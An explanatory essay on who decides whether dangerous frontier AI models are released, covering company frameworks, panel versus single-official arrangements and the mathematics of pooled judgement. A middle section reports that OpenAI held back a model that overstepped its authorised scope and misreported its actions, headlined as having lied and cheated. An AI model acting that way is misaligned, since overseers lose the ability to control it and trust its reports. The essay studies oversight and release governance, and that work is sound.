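# Expert panels and single officials in decisions to release dangerous AI models

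## The release decision and who makes it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them and test each new model before offering it to the public. They test partly for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. After the tests, someone has to make the release decision, which is whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it with limits on its users or functions.

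The decision to release a model can rest with a single named official in a company or government, with a panel that judges the question together, or with an official whom a panel advises. Other fields have used such arrangements for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, consults advisory committees of mostly outside experts on new drugs and then decides for itself. AI companies' rules for these decisions are only a few years old, and the companies wrote most of them.

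### What the tests can settle

OpenAI sets out its procedure step by step in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a route without ready precedent, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems with no human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a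 Critical model also needs them during development.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has a score, set in advance, which indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. If doubt remains, OpenAI can turn to slower and more expensive work, such as biology lab studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. The company runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, and gives it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it.

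Even so, a test score does not establish whether a model has reached a threshold. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. The automated tests also measure the real danger only indirectly, since a model that answers laboratory questions well may still be of little use to someone doing an experiment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) accepts both points. It says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. A score may therefore be low because the testing was weak, or high because the test was easy. In both documents, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

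OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 illustrates how much discretion this leaves. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August, from preliminary evidence, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It tightened security around the model because of that doubt, a practice it had already described in May. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It launched GPT-6 Astra that month, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). So the highest danger rating in the company's scheme shifted the question to the safeguards rather than preventing a release.

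Deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient takes at least as much judgement. For a model over a threshold, OpenAI's staff compile a report on how harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk and the known gaps in the information. The company sets a measurable standard for each safeguard, but it gives no figure for the risk that may remain after all of them, only the phrase "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that it says so publicly, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer.

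Companies can also read the same general trend differently. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring and security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. One company may have been wrong, or their models may have differed, and an outsider had no good way to tell which.

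### Wrongful release and wrongful hold

A company has many options between fully releasing a model and holding it back. It can open the model first to customers whose identity it has checked, cap how much each of them may use it, or keep the weights to itself (the weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it without supervision). Axios reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice from August 2026, treats pre-release tests as a guide to whether to release a model, under what conditions, and how to design its safeguards.

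A decider can release a model that should have been held back (a wrongful release) or hold back a model that was safe enough to release (a wrongful hold). Limited release makes both errors less serious but doesn't rule out either, since the limits can be too loose to contain the danger or stricter than the danger warrants.

A record of release decisions will tend to show the mistake of releasing a dangerous model more clearly than the mistake of holding back a safe one. If a company releases a model and attackers use it to shut down a hospital's network, investigators can examine the attack. If the company holds back a safe model, the loss is the good the model would have done, such as helping defenders find software flaws, and nobody can measure that with any confidence.

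People can judge whether someone should have released a model by what happened afterward or by how sound the reasoning was at the time, and the two judgments can differ. Someone who releases a model with a one in fifty risk of disaster has probably decided badly, but forty-nine times out of fifty no disaster will follow.

### Four arrangements

A company or a government can divide the decision between a person and a panel in four basic ways:

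- One person decides alone. That person may ask others for their views but has no duty to.
- One person decides after a panel's advice. The panel is advisory, and the person may depart from its recommendation.
- A panel's vote binds. Whoever signs the release carries out the result.
- One person decides, and a panel can veto or reverse the decision.

These arrangements produce different outcomes only when the person and the panel disagree. Suppose that each has a settled view and that neither persuades the other:

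| Arrangement | Panel favours release, official favours a hold | Panel favours a hold, official favours release |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | Hold | Release |
| One person decides after advice | Hold | Release, against the advice |
| The panel's vote binds | Release | Hold |
| The panel can veto a release | Hold | Hold |

An official advised by a panel reaches a different decision from one who decides alone only if the advice changes the official's mind or the official expects to have to explain rejecting it. If the panel has a veto over releases, it and the official must both agree to release a model, but either can block the release. This should lead to fewer wrongful releases and more wrongful holds.

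A power to reverse a decision is weaker than a veto in one respect, because it comes after the decision. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded or undo harm that users have already caused. The power to reverse can also be stronger than a veto, because a panel that is able and willing to overturn both releases and refusals to release is effectively a binding panel.

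### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reads the test results and the safeguards report, judges the remaining risk, and sends a recommendation with its reasons to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. Leadership then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

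The details in Appendix B of OpenAI's framework show that the panel is weaker than this outline suggests. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The appendix provides for no vote, so a recommendation issued in the group's name may be the chair's own conclusion over the objections of most members. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI specifies that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The group may still give good advice, but its members are insiders who owe their seats to the person they advise, which makes it very different from a panel of independent judges who vote.

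Some provisions strengthen the group's position. The group has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. It also approves the threat models, the accounts of how a capability could lead to harm on which the thresholds are based, and may consult outside experts. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning and lets employees request a summary of its recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information, so a chief executive who overruled the group would at least leave a record inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November 2026 the company began to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. Evidence from people the chief executive does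 not employ could give the group's recommendations more weight, although evaluating a model does not in itself give these organisations a say in its release.

Appendix B does not require the chief executive to bring a decision to the board before a launch, and if the board learns of a release afterwards, it can only reverse it. This limits the board's power, which otherwise looks like the stronger check.

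Appendix B dates from April 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote the newer document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it refers readers to Appendix B for the governance of releases. It adds one body, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees risk for EU purposes. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, so the division of powers may change. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards, follows a model from contained research environments through internal use to public release.

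A panel also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI gave this work to a Preparedness team, which ran evaluations, forecast risks and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and split its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes the division by subject, but Constantin objects that no single team now has an overall view. This is a real problem for a panel that has to judge a model as a whole, since a model may combine moderate skill in several fields in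 a way that no specialist's report would show. If Jain now has to combine the reports, the panel's view of a model depends more on one person than it did before.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. Before a model goes ahead without stronger safeguards, they must share their decision and the evidence for it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect members of its board. The policy gives neither the board nor the trust a vote on the release. This arrangement resembles a single official deciding after advice, with a second official to catch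 the first one's mistakes, though both work for the company that hopes to sell the model. Anthropic adopted a new version of the policy in 2026, so these details describe the 2025 arrangement.

Google DeepMind comes closest to a binding panel. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company commits to putting a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels into general release only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The company names several internal councils that review such matters, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, but it does not say how a council votes or who may overrule one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a council's vote is binding or the most senior person present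 decides.

### Two decisions in practice

A panel can judge only the cases that reach it. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review new models for major risks before their public release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 New York Times report that he had heard the test used the still unreleased GPT-4, that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch when it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but then confirmed that Bing had shown a small number of users results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

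The episode shows that an approval requirement offers little protection when a product team can reach users without approval. It is not evidence about the quality of the board's judgement, because Microsoft never asked the board to decide. The words staff use also matter a good deal, because if they regard something as a test, they may not think of it as a release that a panel has to see.

OpenAI, by contrast, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026 as an improvement on GPT-6 Astra in handling tasks without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not launch the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor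 in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken during a task. The two results are worse together than either would be alone, because a model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did is hard to supervise.

It is much less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it, but she may not have made it. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a delegate makes release decisions after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's explanation, as the press reported it that week, included neither a recommendation from the group nor the name of the person who decided.

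The formal procedure may not even have produced the hold. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its conduct. Conduct can still matter under the framework, because OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm when a model has High or Critical capability. In that report, OpenAI can argue, among other things, that the model has shown very little deception. Bad results in honesty tests would undercut that argument, and the group might then have recommended a hold. But managers might also have concluded that the product was not ready and never asked the group. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so the decision, if it was right, could count in favour of an advised official, an official acting alone, or ordinary product management.

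Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for what he calls a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. On that view, it does not matter much whether the chief executive or a panel decides, since both work for the company. The obvious reply is that the company's own tests exposed the problem, and an outside decider would have needed access to the same results.

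On the day it confirmed the hold, OpenAI also proposed a much stricter arrangement for training, an earlier stage of development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers would review the documents, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident in their performance reviews. One doubtful manager could therefore stop a training run, whereas under Appendix B the chief executive could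 release a model against the advice of the whole Safety Advisory Group, subject only to reversal by the board.

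## Pooling independent judgements

The mathematical argument for letting several people judge a question goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published what scholars now call the jury theorem. It covers majority votes between two options, one right and one wrong. If every member of the group is more likely than not to pick the right option, and the members err independently, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

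Suppose each member of a panel independently has a 70% chance of being right about whether a model is safe enough to release. In a panel of three, the probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five members and 90.1% with nine. The panel does better than any one member, even though no member's judgement has improved, because a member who makes a mistake usually sits with others who have not made it.

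*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) states that enlarging a panel makes its majority more accurate if members are right more than half the time, and less accurate if they are right less than half the time. When each member is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, a majority of five 31.7% and a majority of nine 26.7%.

### What the theorem assumes

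The theorem assumes that the question has a right answer that doesn't depend on who votes. A release decision meets this condition only if the members share a standard of safety. OpenAI's framework has no agreed figure for acceptable risk, so two members could agree on every fact about a model and still vote differently. Neither would be mistaken, so pooling their votes would not correct an error.

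Members must also be right more often than not, and a member with a good overall record can still fail this condition on a particular kind of case. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann distinguish these two kinds of accuracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Suppose that 90% of the models that reach a panel are safe enough, and that each member approves 90% of the safe models but recognises only 40% of the dangerous ones. Each member is then right 85% of the time. If nine such members err independently within each kind of case, their majority is right 92.6% of the time. But if a hold requires five votes, the majority recognises only 26.7% of the dangerous models, compared with 40% for a single member, so pooling has made the panel worse at the task for which the company set it up.

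Even when every assumption holds, a close vote carries much less information than the size of the panel suggests. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each member's accuracy, q is 1 − p, and d is the number of votes by which the majority won. If each member is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time. A 5–4 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one member alone, because the other eight votes cancel out. An official therefore has far less reason to defer to a 5–4 recommendation than to a 9–0 recommendation, which would be right 99.95% of the time if the members erred independently.

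### Averages and correlated error

Panels can also pool numbers. Suppose that each reviewer estimates the chance that attackers will get past a model's safeguards within a year. Let s² be the variance of one reviewer's error, and let r be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The sum of n reviewers' errors has a variance made up of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of reviewers. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which gives

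s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If r is 0, the variance of the panel's average is s²/n, which approaches zero as the panel grows. If r is above 0, the variance never falls below rs². Statisticians often restate the formula as an effective panel size, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally precise.

| Correlation between errors | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members | No limit on members |
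|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Nine reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are together about as accurate as 2.1 independent reviewers, and adding more reviewers with the same correlation can never raise that figure above 2.5. If one reviewer's estimate is typically off by 12 percentage points, the average of nine independent reviewers is off by 4 points, but the average of the nine correlated reviewers is off by 8.2. Adding a thousand more would reduce that only to 7.6. Three reviewers whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be exactly as accurate as the nine at 0.4.

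The formula also leaves out bias. If every reviewer tends to underestimate the risk by ten points, the average will tend to be ten points too low, even if there are many reviewers and their other errors are independent.

### Why experts err together

A secret ballot or a rule against conferring stops members from influencing each other, but it doesn't guarantee that their judgements are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, votes will still be correlated if they have common causes. Jurors, for example, hear the same witnesses. Experts in one field learned the same methods and concepts, and they may share mistaken beliefs about what AI systems can do. The members of a release panel also read the same test results, usually from the same team.

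A respected colleague can have a similar effect. In one standard model, each member copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this influence into the usual measures of correlation. In the simplest case, where everyone is equally competent, the correlation between two followers' judgements is the square of the probability of copying. If members copy the leader 63% of the time, their judgements have a correlation of about 0.4 with each other.

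Correlated error is easier to measure in panels of AI models than in human panels, because few human panels judge hundreds of cases with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, making the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent.

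Choosing models from different companies did little to help. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators would have been equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on this and two similar tasks. That comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the same annotators supplied the answer key and were not specialists who had all studied one dossier.

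More skilled judges can also make more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Five weaker models, each prompted in two ways to make ten judges, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5.

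The accuracy of a panel's members matters as well as their independence, and diverse members help most when the best available judges are not much better than the rest. Hossain and colleagues combined the five weaker models, each prompted in only one way, with six leading ones. This panel had an effective size of 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, and the mixed panel scored 71.3% against their 68.0%.

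Repeated votes by one model add very little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among votes from the same small model, and going from one vote to five raised one such model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Human experts are not copies of each other, so these figures can't replace measurements of human panels, but they show that the number of votes can greatly overstate the amount of evidence.

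### Nine reviewers and one report

Suppose nine reviewers judge whether a model is safe enough, all using the same test report. In five cases out of six the report is sound, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time. In the sixth case it is misleading, perhaps because the testers failed to draw out everything the model could do, and each reviewer is right only 20% of the time. The reviewers never confer, and for any given report their errors are independent. Overall, each reviewer is right 70% of the time, like the members of the panel at the start of this section.

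Nine fully independent reviewers of that quality would reach the right majority decision 90.1% of the time. These nine do so 82.0% of the time, and adding reviewers cannot raise this above 83.3%, the share of cases in which the report is sound. A unanimous vote is also right only 83.3% of the time. Almost all of the unanimous errors come from misleading reports, because nine reviewers are as likely to agree on the wrong answer when the report is misleading as on the right answer when it is sound. Yet the correlation between any two reviewers is only about 0.24, which a company checking its panel might find reassuring.

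The numbers are invented, but the ceiling is a general result. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's revised jury theorem, members usually judge better than chance, but do worse than chance when the facts before them are misleading. If misleading facts are rare enough, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared facts support the right answer, plus half the probability that they support neither answer.

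Krishna Ladha reached a related conclusion in 1992 by working with the correlation between votes. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), he derived conditions, in terms of average competence and overall dependence, under which a majority vote is still more accurate than the panel's average member. Strong positive correlation can keep a majority from approaching certainty, however large the panel. Negative correlation, where one member tends to be right when another is wrong, can make a majority more accurate than independence would. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* also notes that panels with identical pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often their majorities are right. The effective panel size is therefore only a rough guide for votes, although it is exact for the variance of an average.

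Larger groups can do worse than smaller ones when they face a mix of easy and misleading questions, because more votes make the wrong answer more likely on the misleading ones. The Santa Fe Institute reports that, in work by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, groups of about five to seven randomly chosen members were likely to outperform larger ones on qualitative questions, such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms.

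A company with nine reviewers could improve their majority decision more by commissioning more reports than by appointing more reviewers. If three teams test the model separately, each with the same five-in-six chance of producing a sound report, and three reviewers read each report, the majority of the nine is right 85.5% of the time. That is better than any number of reviewers could do with one report. The improvement depends on the teams making different mistakes, which they may not do if they all use the same tests or the company denies all of them the same access.

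### One excellent judge

Someone who prefers a single official can accept all of this and reply that one excellent judge is better than a crowd of ordinary ones. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out in 1982 when that is true. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) explains that the best way to combine independent votes, when both answers are equally likely beforehand, is to give each member a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that member's accuracy. A member who is right half the time gets no weight, and the weight grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. If one member outweighs all the others together, the best rule is to follow that member's recommendation.

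With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. Two of the weaker judges have a combined weight of 1.69, so they should never overrule the stronger one. A panel of the three with equal votes would be right 86.8% of the time, less often than the strong judge alone. With four of the weaker judges, the best rule is to follow the strong judge unless all four disagree with that judge, which is right 91.7% of the time. Equal votes among those five would be right only 89.0% of the time. So adding ordinary judges can improve on an excellent one, but a small panel with equal votes may do worse than the excellent judge alone. An official who takes a panel's advice can give more weight to its better members, which a binding panel with equal votes cannot do.

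Somewhat weaker members can still be worth adding when the existing members are about equally good. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove in *Are Two Better than One?* that two newcomers make a majority vote more accurate if their combined weight exceeds that of the strongest existing member. Adding members with accuracies of 60% and 65% to a group whose members are all right 70% of the time meets this condition. The gain may be small, though. If the existing group is one person, accuracy rises from 70% to 71.9%.

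*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooled readings of spine images were more accurate than the average reader's, but more accurate than the best reader's only if the readers had similar levels of skill. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that the pooled diagnoses of non-specialists, who had worked on online cases separately, were more accurate than those of single specialists working on cases from their own field.

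The main difficulty with relying on the best judge is identifying them. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, whom the Wall Street Journal named in early 2006 as the most accurate of roughly 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Studies reviewed in the paper found that people could often identify a group's better members but not its best one, and that confidence and talkativeness misled them. In Kohli's test, the best AI model on each task matched or beat the panel of nine, but the best model differed between the first and second tasks, and nobody could have identified either without the answer key.

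As a compromise between relying on the best judge and averaging everyone, Mannes and colleagues propose ranking judges by past performance and averaging the top few. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 economic forecasts. Groups of three to six consistently did better than the top-ranked judge and at least as well as the whole crowd. The published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), recommends five judges, based on simulations and 90 data sets. A small group excludes the weakest judges and keeps most of the benefit of averaging, and no one has to identify the single best judge.

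People tend to undervalue the benefit of averaging judgements. When Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters with typical errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, 67 of 96 respondents expected the average of their forecasts to be off by 30. It would usually be off by less, because some forecasts would be too high and others too low, so their errors would partly cancel.

Longer records allow finer distinctions. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, which used forecasts by 1,233 people about almost 200 current events, weighting people by how much each had improved the group's forecasts worked better than counting everyone equally. A release panel will have a far shorter record. If a reviewer has been right in seven decisions out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%. The best weight for their vote would be negative at 35%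 and, at 93%, higher than that of the excellent judge above. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracies are unknown, no single voting rule is best for every possible set of accuracies.

Even ten decisions with known outcomes would be hard to find, since a wrongful hold may never be discovered. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to rate judges without knowing the right answers, by counting how often each one agrees with the majority. It works when errors are independent, because competent people then agree more often than incompetent people do. But among the nine reviewers with the misleading report, whoever noticed that the report was wrong would disagree with the majority and get the lowest rating.

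## Voting rules and the cost of each kind of error

Overall accuracy gives equal weight to wrongful releases and wrongful holds, but the two are rarely equally harmful. A panel can make one of these errors less often by changing how many votes a release requires, but it will then make the other more often. Whether a panel judges better than one person therefore depends on its voting rule and on how much harm each error does.

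### Five judges

Suppose that five judges each vote to release a model or to hold it back. Each judge clears a dangerous model 20% of the time and objects to a safe one 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If release needs four votes, the panel releases a dangerous model when exactly four judges clear it, which has a probability of 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.64%, or when all five do, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. It holds back a safe model when at least two judges object, which happens 26.3% of the time. The same method gives the figures for the other rules:

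| Votes needed for release | Wrongful releases (share of dangerous models) | Wrongful holds (share of safe models) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20% | 20% |
| One of five | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| Two of five | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67.2% |

Only the three-vote rule results in fewer errors of both kinds than the single judge. A panel that needs only one vote to release a model lets through more than three times as many dangerous models as the single judge, and a panel that requires unanimity holds back more than three times as many safe ones.

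### What each error costs

To choose among these rules, someone has to decide how bad each error is. Let a wrongful hold cost one unit and a wrongful release 100, and suppose that 5% of the models under review are dangerous. The expected loss, which is the average cost of errors per model, is then

0.05 × 100 × (wrongful release rate) + 0.95 × (wrongful hold rate).

This comes to 1.19 for the single judge, 0.34 for the panel when release requires three votes, 0.28 with four and 0.64 with all five. Requiring five votes instead of four prevents very few wrongful releases, because the four-vote rule already stops more than 99% of dangerous models, but it holds back another 41% of the safe ones. The panel does worse than a single judge if it requires only one vote (3.36) or two (1.32).

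Other cost ratios give a different order:

| Rule | Wrongful release costs 10 times a wrongful hold | 100 times | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 0.29 | 1.19 | 10.19 | 50.19 |
| Three of five | 0.08 | 0.34 | 2.95 | 14.54 |
| Four of five | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 1.93 |
| All five | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Hold back every model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

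If wrongly releasing a model is 10 times as bad as wrongly withholding one, a panel that must agree unanimously to release does worse than a single judge. If it is 1,000 times as bad, even a panel that decides by majority does worse than never releasing any model.

The odds that a model is safe determine where the best rule changes. These odds start at 19 to 1. A judge is four times as likely to clear a safe model as a dangerous one, so each vote for release multiplies the odds by four and each objection divides them by four. The odds are 76 to 1 after a 3–2 vote for release, 1,216 to 1 after a 4–1 vote, and 19,456 to 1 after a 5–0 vote. A release is worth the risk when the odds exceed the cost ratio. The best rule therefore requires three votes at ratios from 4.75 to 76, four from 76 to 1,216, and five from 1,216 to 19,456. At higher ratios, even a unanimous vote doesn't justify a release.

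Nobody knows the true ratio for an AI model. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so if a wrongful hold cost a billion dollars and every wrongful release led to severe harm, the ratio would be in the hundreds. Many wrongful releases would do less damage, which would lower the ratio. But requiring four votes is best across a sixteenfold range of ratios, so a company could choose sensibly from a rough estimate. It would also have to estimate what share of its models are dangerous. If only 1% were, requiring three votes would be best up to a ratio of 396.

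### A more cautious official

These comparisons are unfair to the single judge because they let only the panel adjust its caution. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, release is justified only when the odds that the model is safe exceed 100 to 1. A judge's favorable reading raises those odds only to 76 to 1. A judge with nothing but a yes-or-no reading should therefore withhold every model, which lowers the expected loss from 1.19 to 0.95.

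A real official is more confident in some judgments than in others, and can require more confidence before releasing a model. Suppose that the evidence gives each judge a score, that the scores of safe and dangerous models follow two bell curves with the same spread, and that a cut-off midway between them produces the 20% error rates. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, an official who raises the cut-off to reflect this will release 3.4% of dangerous models and hold back 55.8% of safe ones, for a loss of 0.70. Caution alone closes a little over half of the gap between the single judge's loss of 1.19 and the panel's 0.28. The rest of the panel's advantage comes from having four more readings of the evidence.

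But an official can get those readings by asking for them. An official who consults the five judges and releases a model only when four are in favour will make the same decisions as a panel with a binding four-vote rule. If the judges report their scores instead of votes, and the official averages them, the loss falls to 0.12, because a vote doesn't show whether a judge was nearly certain or barely persuaded. The official can also require more agreement for a model that could do more damage. However, nothing prevents the official from releasing a model on one vote.

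### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general theory of this trade-off. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) they compared two ways of organising decisions about projects, which they called hierarchies and polyarchies, and in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) they added committees. In a hierarchy, a project goes up through several levels and any level can stop it. In a polyarchy, a project that one unit rejects can go to another, and it proceeds as soon as any unit accepts it. In a committee, all members review every project, and a project proceeds if enough of them approve it.

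A hierarchy of five therefore makes the same errors as a five-member committee that requires unanimity, and a polyarchy of five makes the same errors as one that needs only one vote to approve. The hierarchy and polyarchy need fewer reviews than a committee because a hierarchy stops at the first rejection and a polyarchy at the first approval. With the five judges above, a committee always makes five reviews, while a hierarchy averages 3.3 and a polyarchy 1.4. Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy is likely to be the slowest, since every project it accepts has to pass each level in turn, while a committee's members can work at the same time.

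If a team leader, the head of safety and the chief executive must each approve a model in turn, the company is a hierarchy in this sense, even if it regards the chief executive as the sole decider. Each added level makes a wrongful release less likely and a wrongful hold more likely.

Sah and Stiglitz prove that a committee should require more votes when more of the projects it faces are bad or when the bad ones do more damage. When the two kinds of individual error are equally likely, the best rule also moves closer to a simple majority as members become more skilled or the committee grows. If each of the five judges erred 10% of the time instead of 20%, the best requirement at a cost ratio of 100 would be three votes. With nine judges who each erred 20% of the time, it would be six votes, a smaller share than four of five, and the loss would fall from 0.28 to 0.10. Correlated errors would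 reduce that gain, but a company worried about wrongful release could still do better by adding reviewers than by requiring its existing ones to be unanimous.

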